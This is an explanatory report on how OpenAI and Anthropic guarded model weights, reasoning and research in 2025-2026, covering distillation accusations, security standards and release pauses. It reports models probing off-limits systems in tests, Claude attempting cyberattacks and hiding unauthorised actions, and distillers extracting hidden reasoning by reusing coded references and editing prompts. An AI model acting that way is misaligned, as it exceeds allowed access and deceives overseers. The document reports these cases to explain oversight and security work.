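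Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused part of its AI development over safety. The company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That is hard to reconcile with its own statement, which named the incident first among the reasons for the changes and described a pause immediately after it. But OpenAI had also committed in its Preparedness Framework to pausing development at the Critical level, so Astra might have forced a slowdown without the incident. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether.

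Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* summarises the company's statement without testing it. The claim of high costs deserves some caution, since a company that wants to look responsible has a reason to emphasise them. The admission about gaps in monitoring is more believable because it reflects badly on OpenAI. The company can now also be held to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its official framework under California's law and as its public summary of how it protects its models under a European Union code of practice.

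In 2024 OpenAI mainly worried that people might copy its weights and secrets. *Path to Astra* instead named two dangers: malicious people using the model, and the model itself taking unauthorised actions. It noted that the second danger exists during development as well as after release. Besides the incident, OpenAI had some evidence of this from one simulated hacking exercise, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, tried to get at off-limits systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

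Many of the old defences are useful against both people and models. A list of approved internet addresses makes it harder for an employee to send out a file and for a model to contact a system it was not supposed to touch. But approval by several colleagues does not help if the threat is a program that already has permission to run, so OpenAI also needed the sandboxes and constant monitoring. It continued to guard against theft, and its August measures included better encryption and protection of weights. Anyone who stole a copy of Astra could use its strong hacking abilities.

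### What OpenAI released with gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, a month after the Financial Times story, OpenAI let anyone download two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). The larger one roughly matched o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models, on the main reasoning tests. It was further behind the stronger o3, scoring 81.3% to o3's 88.8% on a knowledge test in 14 languages.

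OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) includes many of the kinds of detail the company left out of its GPT-4 report, including model size, architecture and training hardware.

| | Released | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Both models, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell them | OpenAI's flagship models, and versions of gpt-oss that it had trained to be dangerous for testing |
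| Architecture | Number of layers, types of attention, and how the model is divided into "experts" | The designs of its closed models |
| Training | Nvidia H100 chips, with 2.1 million chip-hours for the larger model | The training code and the details of its reinforcement learning |
| Data | "Trillions of tokens" of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge | The dataset and a list of its sources |
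| Software | The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and tools for running the models | The software behind its commercial products |

Before the release, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that OpenAI had deliberately used only publicly known components so that it could publish a useful model without leaking its intellectual property. The model card describes the routing mechanism, which decides which experts handle each token. A simple calculation scores all 128 experts in each layer of the larger model, picks the best four, and combines their outputs in proportion to their scores. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, supported Patel's view by incorrectly reporting that the card omits this mechanism.

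OpenAI also claimed to have trained the models with its "most advanced" techniques. This seems to contradict Patel, but both could be largely right. Anyone who downloads a model can see its architecture, so OpenAI had a reason to use a familiar one. The weights do not directly reveal how OpenAI trained them, so it could use secret methods and still keep most of the details private. Aleksa Gordić, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told Goldman that this was the best a company could do if it wanted to help the public without risking its business.

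OpenAI released its open model later than planned. It had announced the model in March 2025 and postponed it indefinitely in July over safety concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. To find out what an attacker could do with the weights, OpenAI trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, and not to refuse requests. Neither version reached the "High" level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, one step below Critical. Three groups of outside experts reviewed the method.

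OpenAI also tested other companies' open models on biology and found that on most tests at least one of them came close to the dangerous version of gpt-oss. This comparison resembles its reasoning about GPT-2 in 2019, when it released the full model after other developers had built similar ones. Goldman reported that OpenAI declined to compare the usefulness of gpt-oss with that of Chinese open models such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's. Goldman saw the release as a response to competition from those models.

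OpenAI has since released at least one small open model, a tool called Privacy Filter, but there is little sign of a successor to gpt-oss. In spring 2026, a user on the company's forum was still asking for one in *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*. All the products listed on OpenAI's release page from July to November 2026 were closed, though the list may be incomplete. The safety case for gpt-oss would not apply to OpenAI's recent flagship models, because it depended on the model staying below the High capability level. OpenAI released its first model with High cybersecurity capability in February 2026, and Astra is one level higher.

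## How did claims of copying through model outputs change what outsiders can see?

Shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of training R1 on answers from OpenAI's models. A customer can collect a model's answers without breaking into anything, so OpenAI's internal barriers could not prevent this. Since then, American developers have shown customers less of how their models reason and checked more carefully who those customers are. By September 2026, Anthropic and three US security agencies had between them named eight Chinese companies in similar accusations.

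### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model. The developer writes prompts that cover the skill it wants, such as fixing software bugs. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the teacher's step-by-step reasoning if available. After discarding the poor answers, it trains the student on the rest. For each token in a saved answer, the training program computes −log p, where p is the probability the student assigned to that token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. It then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the sum of these values. With enough examples, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written.

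A teacher model's reasoning is especially valuable because it contains intermediate steps that the student model can learn to use on new problems. The teacher can also grade the student's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had used Claude models to grade answers against a rubric, which would supply the rewards for reinforcement learning.

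In written testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan described distillation as one way for Chinese developers to cope with a shortage of computing power. Distillation still requires chips, because the developer has to train the student model.

Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Whether they may distil another developer's model depends mainly on its licence or terms of service.

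| Activity | What the copier gets | Is it allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Distilling one's own model, or an open one whose licence permits it | A smaller model with some of the teacher's abilities | Yes |
| Distilling a closed model against its developer's terms | An imitation of some abilities, strongest on the skills the prompts covered | No, it breaches a contract; fake identities or stolen payment cards may also make it fraud |
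| Stealing weights | The model itself, ready to run | No, it is theft of a trade secret |

Like theft, distillation can undo a developer's safeguards, because a student does not reliably learn the teacher's refusals.

The law on unauthorised distillation is unsettled. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. Osmonbekov (2026) reported that US export controls did not cover it.

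### OpenAI's case against DeepSeek

In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but it gave no details. It also began raising the matter privately, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026).

OpenAI was more specific in a letter to the House of Representatives' select committee on China on 12 February 2026. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) says OpenAI released the letter publicly. OpenAI wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions by using third-party services that hid where the requests came from. It also wrote that DeepSeek's employees had written code to collect American models' outputs automatically. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report appeared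 in The News.

A signed letter to Congress is better evidence than a remark to a newspaper, but outsiders still cannot inspect the account records behind it. Even if every statement in it is true, the letter does not show how much of R1's ability came from OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek's papers describe using a lot of synthetic data, most of it from DeepSeek's own models. According to its technical report on V3, an internal version of R1 generated reasoning examples for V3, and an older DeepSeek model generated examples for tasks such as creative writing. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek described using about 800,000 examples, most generated with its own models, to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. When *Nature* published a version of that paper in September 2025, DeepSeek said in the accompanying material that it had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI,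 but acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text generated by OpenAI's models.

Mahmood, who also testified to Congress in April 2026, pointed out that DeepSeek had described using external data to improve R1. External data need not come from an American model, so this description is not an admission of copying. Stray ChatGPT answers on the web could explain some resemblance between the companies' models, but they would not explain employees writing code to collect outputs.

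### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic published its first detailed accusation on 23 February 2026, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusation to seven companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
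|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total; accused of secretly running a service that resold access to American models |
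| SenseTime | Not accused | No total; accused of buying other people's conversations with Claude |

DeepSeek, the best-known of the accused companies, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges in February. The later totals are far larger, but they cover different periods, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting the traffic.

Anthropic partly explained how it identified the companies. It compared internet addresses and the technical data attached to requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. It traced certain DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

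In the September report, Anthropic said Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers Claude's replies, and saved the exchanges for training. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The forwarded material included login details for a Russian government database and surveillance footage from a user whom Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with the Chinese military.

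Anthropic made these claims under its own name, and they are specific enough for the accused companies to answer. But Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. It defended those restrictions in the February post by arguing that China's rapid progress depended significantly on American models. Its best evidence for this is its own research, which found that distillation could greatly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these companies had collected. That finding makes a large benefit plausible, but the research did not measure how much any of the companies' models gained.

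### What US officials added

The White House took up the accusations in April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, wrote a memo accusing foreign companies, mainly Chinese ones, of "industrial-scale" distillation (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 5 June, the White House told government agencies to work with companies against the practice.

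In July, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop its Kimi K3 model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and trade restrictions, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026).

Anthropic's September report gives little support to the Fable claim. Anthropic says the campaigns it traced to particular companies targeted its Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu. US officials may have had other evidence that they did not publish.

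The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the most sweeping accusation on 8 September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies, including StepFun, which was not on Anthropic's list. It called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

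Some of the advisory's details are wrong or weak. The agencies listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek later updated both of its models, but using GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5 for those updates would fall outside the agencies' dates. The agencies also listed gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI gives that model away under a licence that lets anyone build on it. These problems make it unwise to treat the advisory as independent proof of every claim in it, though they do not refute the broader accusation.

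### Replies from China

Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's performance came from original changes to its architecture. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several researchers complained that US officials had offered no evidence, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. But a company can design a new architecture and still train it on another model's answers, so these innovations don't rule out distillation.

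The Chinese government rejected the accusations and made one of its own. In July, it said American companies used Chinese examples to train their models, The Straits Times reported in *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026). After the September advisory, a foreign ministry spokesperson told reporters that China's progress came from "technological self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures.

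The complaint about double standards has supporters in the United States. Fortune (2026) mentioned Anthropic's grievance alongside the $1.5 billion it had agreed to pay to settle authors' copyright claims. In July, Nvidia published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft and others, urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised collection of data. But defending distillation in general does not address the allegation that companies used fake accounts and disguised their traffic.

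China's internet regulator seems to have taken part of Anthropic's report seriously. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported on 22 September, citing unnamed people, that the Cyberspace Administration of China was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had sent sensitive user data to Claude. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) says the regulator summoned all seven companies that Anthropic had named and questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot. The regulator had not decided on any penalty, and neither company had commented publicly.

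If the report is accurate, the regulator was concerned about Chinese data leaving the country rather than about American abilities being brought in. That would explain why it concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose customers' data Anthropic described in detail, instead of Alibaba, which allegedly ran by far the largest campaign. The inquiry does not confirm that either company distilled Claude.

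### What developers hid, and from whom

Reasoning was the first thing developers hid. When OpenAI released an early version of o1 in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and withheld the original. It cited competitive advantage, user experience and its own wish to monitor the reasoning. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, so the copying claims against DeepSeek cannot have started the practice.

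Anthropic also gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning. The API returns the summary with a coded reference to the full text, which Claude can look up later in the conversation. Anthropic said Moonshot and DeepSeek had got around this by saving the reference, opening a new conversation and getting Claude to turn the reference back into the full text. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning, because attackers often edit them to make Claude reveal that reasoning.

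**Identity checks** came next. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document to use some advanced models through its API. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it does not serve, and it bans accounts that fail. In February 2026, it said it had also tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

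**Limits by country and ownership** exclude some customers regardless of their conduct. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In September 2025, citing national security and the risk of distillation, it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another unsupported country. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore excluded even if it has never misused a model.

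These restrictions have not kept determined companies out. Resellers known as "transfer stations" open accounts under false identities, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Some safeguards seem to help, though the evidence here is Anthropic's account of its own defences. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's hacking skills and turned instead to copying models that its staff considered less protected, including an older Claude.

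### The cost to legitimate researchers

Researchers who study whether a model reasons honestly need to see the reasoning itself, because a summary can leave out the step in which the model decided to mislead its user or exploit a flaw in a test. Some researchers also edit a conversation to test whether the model's stated reasons drive its answers, and Anthropic's newer restriction makes that harder on new accounts. METR saw raw reasoning from four developers in early 2026 only because those companies chose to provide it, so a graduate student with an ordinary API account cannot repeat METR's work.

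Honest research can also look like distillation. Anthropic said it looks for huge numbers of repetitive prompts aimed at a narrow set of skills. Researchers measuring how often a model gives biased or dangerous answers may also send thousands of variations on one question. They risk a blocked request, a demand for identity documents or a ban. The stricter checks on educational and security research accounts directly affect these researchers. Anthropic did not say how many legitimate users its checks had delayed or turned away.

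The NSA, CISA and FBI advised companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the collected answers would be less useful for training. This could do more damage than refusing to answer, because a researcher whom a company wrongly suspected would get altered answers without knowing it, and might publish findings about behaviour that ordinary users never see. A researcher who was refused would at least know that something was missing. Anthropic said in February that it was developing ways to make outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers, but that depends on telling distillers and legitimate customers apart.

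### Did the DeepSeek allegation cause OpenAI's clampdown?

The identity checks OpenAI introduced in April 2025 look much more like a response to DeepSeek's alleged copying than its fingerprint readers and information tenting do. The checks apply to API customers and came three months after DeepSeek released R1. The Decoder presented the fingerprint readers and tenting as a response too, but neither can stop an outsider from training a model on API outputs.

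The allegation could still have affected internal security indirectly. A company that collects o1's answers does not learn how OpenAI trained the model to reason. Once OpenAI believed a rival was collecting them, it had more reason to protect the training method, which could leak through staff. R1 also showed how quickly a competitor could catch up, whether or not it had copied anything. Either concern could have persuaded executives to spend more on security or to tighten rules that predated R1, such as the tenting around o1.

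## How does Anthropic publish safety research while guarding its models?

In March 2023, the same month that OpenAI stopped disclosing how it built its flagship models, Anthropic explained which research it would keep private. It publishes work on making models safe and generally holds back work that makes them more capable. It protects its model weights under a separate security standard, which it wrote for itself and activated in 2025. By November 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed training its next one until it could better protect the weights.

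### The publication rule

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three kinds. Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general, for instance by making training more efficient. Alignment capabilities research looks for ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Alignment science checks whether those methods work, partly through interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Anthropic wrote that it generally does not publish capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress in AI capabilities, but it placed no such limit on the other two kinds.

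OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld the details of GPT-4. Anthropic gave only a safety reason, although keeping an efficient training method private also keeps it from rivals. However, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its frontier safety framework, allows the company to redact parts of its public risk reports to protect trade secrets, including technical details of its models and training methods.

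Safety research and capabilities research are hard to separate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This makes the model less likely to do harm and also a much better product. Anthropic acknowledged that people who work on AI safety often debate whether this "really" was safety research, and said it believed it was. A rival can profit from such a method as much as from a purely commercial one, so the rule for publishing seems to depend on the research's main purpose.

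Anthropic also promised in 2023 to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities, even when it did not publish the methods behind them. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude to the public only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Anthropic has since become much more willing to show what its strongest models can do, though it still withholds how it built them. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would not push the frontier forward. Anthropic later released models, including Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advancing the frontier, and according to the post it never clearly acknowledged a change of policy. Mills (2026),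 in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that one of the company's mathematicians used an unreleased version of Claude in 2026 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends staying at the frontier. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes and copy its practices to attract the same recruits. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field.

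In his notes *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, Matuschak found that the 2023 statement did not explain why other laboratories would pay attention to published safety work. Anthropic has since offered some evidence that they do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies now use filters against biological weapons that resemble Anthropic's. The timing fits Amodei's account but doesn't prove that they were following Anthropic.

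### What outsiders can do with the research

Anthropic's *Research* page lists 50 posts on alignment, 39 from the team that tests models for dangerous abilities, and 35 on interpretability. It also has headings for subjects such as economics and engineering, but none for capabilities research. Readers can do much more with some of this work than with the rest.

Interpretability research can be the easiest to reuse. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described in *Circuits Updates* an improved tool for reading the concepts a model is using partway through its calculations. A language model processes text in layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. The original tool, the Jacobian lens, uses Jacobians, tables showing how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. It averages these tables over many positions in a text to get one table per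 layer, which translates the model's state into readable concepts. But some positions give very noisy tables, which spoil the average.

The new version, the J++ lens, sorts the model's states at each layer into clusters and fits a separate table (J₁, J₂ and so on) to each cluster. It then combines the tables as w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + …, where the w's are learned multipliers. In practice, the multipliers mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. In the researchers' tests, the new lens revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the old one did.

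Ayonrinde and Lindsey released their code and the finished lenses, along with an online demonstration on one of Alibaba's open Qwen models. Anyone can check the method on Qwen or adapt it to another open model, but outsiders can't apply it to Claude because the lens requires the model's internal numbers and Anthropic's API returns only text.

Some of the work on dangerous capabilities has a practical use. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page links to a service that searches open-source projects for security flaws if they opt in. Their maintainers can then fix the flaws without access to the model that found them.

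Incident reports and system cards give readers facts they could not collect themselves. According to its *Alignment* page, Anthropic published examples on 9 October 2026 of unintended actions Claude took during tests and in use by Anthropic's own staff. In the system card for two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Customers who had planned to supervise the model by reading its reasoning now know that this method is becoming less dependable, but they have to take Anthropic's word for it because the API returns only a summary of the reasoning.

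### The interpretability team's new priorities

The same finding helped change what Anthropic's interpretability researchers work on. The team had mainly tried to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

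Lindsey said developers need ways to inspect models' internal activity directly, because models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down and Anthropic has more misbehaviour to investigate. Claude and other AI systems had attempted cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Explaining such behaviour often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

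This shift could make the team's research more useful but harder to check. Other researchers can test a general method on an open model, as they can with the J++ lens. But investigating why Claude attacked a particular system requires Claude's weights and records of the incident, both of which Anthropic holds. The company would also have a new reason for secrecy if publishing how a monitor works helped someone evade it. Lindsey still considers it part of the team's job to explain the causes of such incidents clearly to the public.

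### How Anthropic guards its weights

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, published in July 2023, called for "two-party control" of every system that developers use to build, train, host or deploy frontier models. Under this arrangement, no employee has permanent access to a critical system or can gain access alone. An employee who needs access has to give a colleague a business reason, and the permission expires after a limited time. Anthropic said it was putting these controls in place itself, and it wanted the US government to require such controls from AI companies that sold to it.

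Two-party control became part of the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard, which Anthropic activated in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard is meant for models that can significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was such a model, though it had not established that it was.

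Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, and its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main ones. To access the model weights, an employee must log in with a physical security key, justify the request and get a second person's approval. Company computers run only approved programs. Some changes to sensitive code need additional reviews, and Claude helps with routine reviews. Security and related work occupied 5.2% of Anthropic's employees, within the 5–10% the company had expected the Level 3 standard to require.

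Limits on outbound data are the least conventional of these controls. They work because model weights are large files, which take a long time to copy over a slow connection. At one gigabyte a second, a thief could copy a two-terabyte file in about 33 minutes. At one megabyte a second, it would take about 23 days, giving the company much longer to notice and block the traffic. (These speeds are illustrative, as Anthropic has not published its limits.) In 2025 Anthropic called its version preliminary and said it expected eventually to set the limits so low that even an intruder who had taken over much of its network would struggle to remove the weights undetected.

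This defence does little to protect algorithmic secrets, which may fit into a short message. Anthropic wrote that it protected its other intellectual property through a broader security programme, but the ASL-3 standard is about model weights.

### Which thieves the standard covers

The standard is supposed to stop most attackers, but Anthropic excluded some of the most capable.

| Covered by ASL-3 security | Excluded |
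|---|---|
| Criminal hackers, hacktivists and terrorist groups | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop new attacks using unknown software flaws |
| State-backed hackers using broad, untargeted methods | State-backed hackers who specifically target Anthropic |
| Corporate espionage teams | Employees working for a state |
| Employees with no access to systems that process the weights | Employees who have such access or can request it |

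Surprisingly, ASL-3 does not cover theft by employees with access, the people best placed to steal the weights. RAND's third security level (SL3) does cover them, so ASL-3 is weaker in this respect despite the similar name.

Anthropic introduced this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated the standard. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It argued that the danger from weapons came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably gets around them) was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that few employees could steal a model, so they hardly changed the risk. But a single thief could give the model to everyone by posting the weights online, so the argument is sound only if an employee who stole them would probably keep them or sell them to very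 few buyers.

Two-party control offers some protection against these employees. In Nevo's example of 50 trusted employees, each 98% likely to be honest, the chance of a leak was about 64% because one thief was enough. If a theft takes two dishonest people, the chance is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴⁹, or about 26%. The chance is lower if the two never discover each other, but higher if a dishonest employee can trick an honest colleague into approving a request. Anthropic has therefore made theft harder for trusted insiders, but its exclusion means it does not promise to stop them.

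### How the Responsible Scaling Policy changed

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. Several revisions changed how the company protects its models or who can see its assessments of them.

| Version | Change to security or disclosure |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Tied stricter safeguards to more capable models |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Defined ASL-3 by the result it should achieve instead of by specific measures; dropped a promise to protect ASL-2 models, the level below, from distillation |
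| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded employees with access to weights from ASL-3 security |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do; introduced regular Risk Reports |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Required Anthropic to share full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, and to disclose any redactions in the public version |

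Version 3.0 made the largest change. Anthropic had previously committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It now promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and recommends more for the whole industry. It thinks developers would probably need security of roughly RAND's SL4 for models that could automate AI research or replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, but it does not promise to reach that level unilaterally. Google DeepMind's framework attaches a similar condition to SL4.

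Anthropic (2026) said the safeguards it had planned for more powerful models might be impossible to put in place without help from other companies or governments. It cited RAND's judgment that SL5 was not yet possible. Anthropic could have formally kept its commitment by making the policy's higher levels easy to meet, but said this would have gone against the policy's purpose. It also argued that if a careful developer paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace of development.

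As it applies to theft, this argument is strongest when several companies have similar models. A thief who can take an equally capable model from a less secure rival gains little by breaking into Anthropic. If Anthropic is well ahead, its security matters much more. The policy allows for such a lead. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained.

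Anthropic also plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or by the models themselves. This would help protect against the insiders ASL-3 doesn't cover. But the plan is part of the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

In the July 2026 change, Anthropic restricted internal access further, explaining that some information was important for judging a model's risk but too sensitive to share with every employee, especially as the company grew. Most staff now see a version with minimal redactions. As a result, fewer people could leak a secret, but fewer could also object that the public version leaves out something important.

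### Weak points and a leak

Anthropic runs its models on other companies' computers, so those companies also hold its weights. A critic argues in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that weights can be no safer than the provider that holds them. Anthropic has promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and the critic reads this as including teams at the providers themselves. Anthropic probably could not stop those teams, so on that reading it was probably breaking its own policy.

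Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including access approval and protection against their own insiders. This addresses part of the criticism, but outsiders can't see how well the partners comply. The dispute also depends on how to interpret Anthropic's promise. If the policy treats a partner's staff like Anthropic's own, those with access to the weights may be outside its scope.

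Other failures have involved Claude's behaviour or Anthropic's documents. The interpretability team has been investigating cyberattacks that show Anthropic did not always contain its models, which is a separate problem from model theft.

A draft AI bill written by Anthropic also leaked in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it was not clearly better than passing no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. The leak did not put the model weights at risk, since a draft bill doesn't help anyone run or rebuild a model, but it revealed a position that Anthropic had not chosen to publish. A month later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic may have changed its mind,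 or may have meant the draft as an opening offer.

### Holding models back in 2026

In 2025 Anthropic let organisations it had vetted bypass certain filters on Opus 4, so that legitimate scientists could do work the filters might otherwise block. By late 2026 it was considering whether to release its most powerful models at all.

On 24 November, Mills reported for Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates described models that were difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models internal.

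The sources were anonymous, but they were numerous and disagreed about what to do, which makes a coordinated story less likely. The companies' replies also fit parts of the account. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back, and had already delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for one model to allow for more security. The spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Employees and the model itself would still have access, and the model could still be stolen.

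Six days later, Amodei gave details of the delay and announced other measures:

- Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.
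- It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
- It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on improving future models. This is an experiment.
- It has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's.

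One of the first two measures delays the creation of a model and the other limits who can use a finished one, though some headlines conflated them. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. He also wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of security than it then had, a notable admission less than two weeks after the company went public. The revised policy did not clearly require him to wait.

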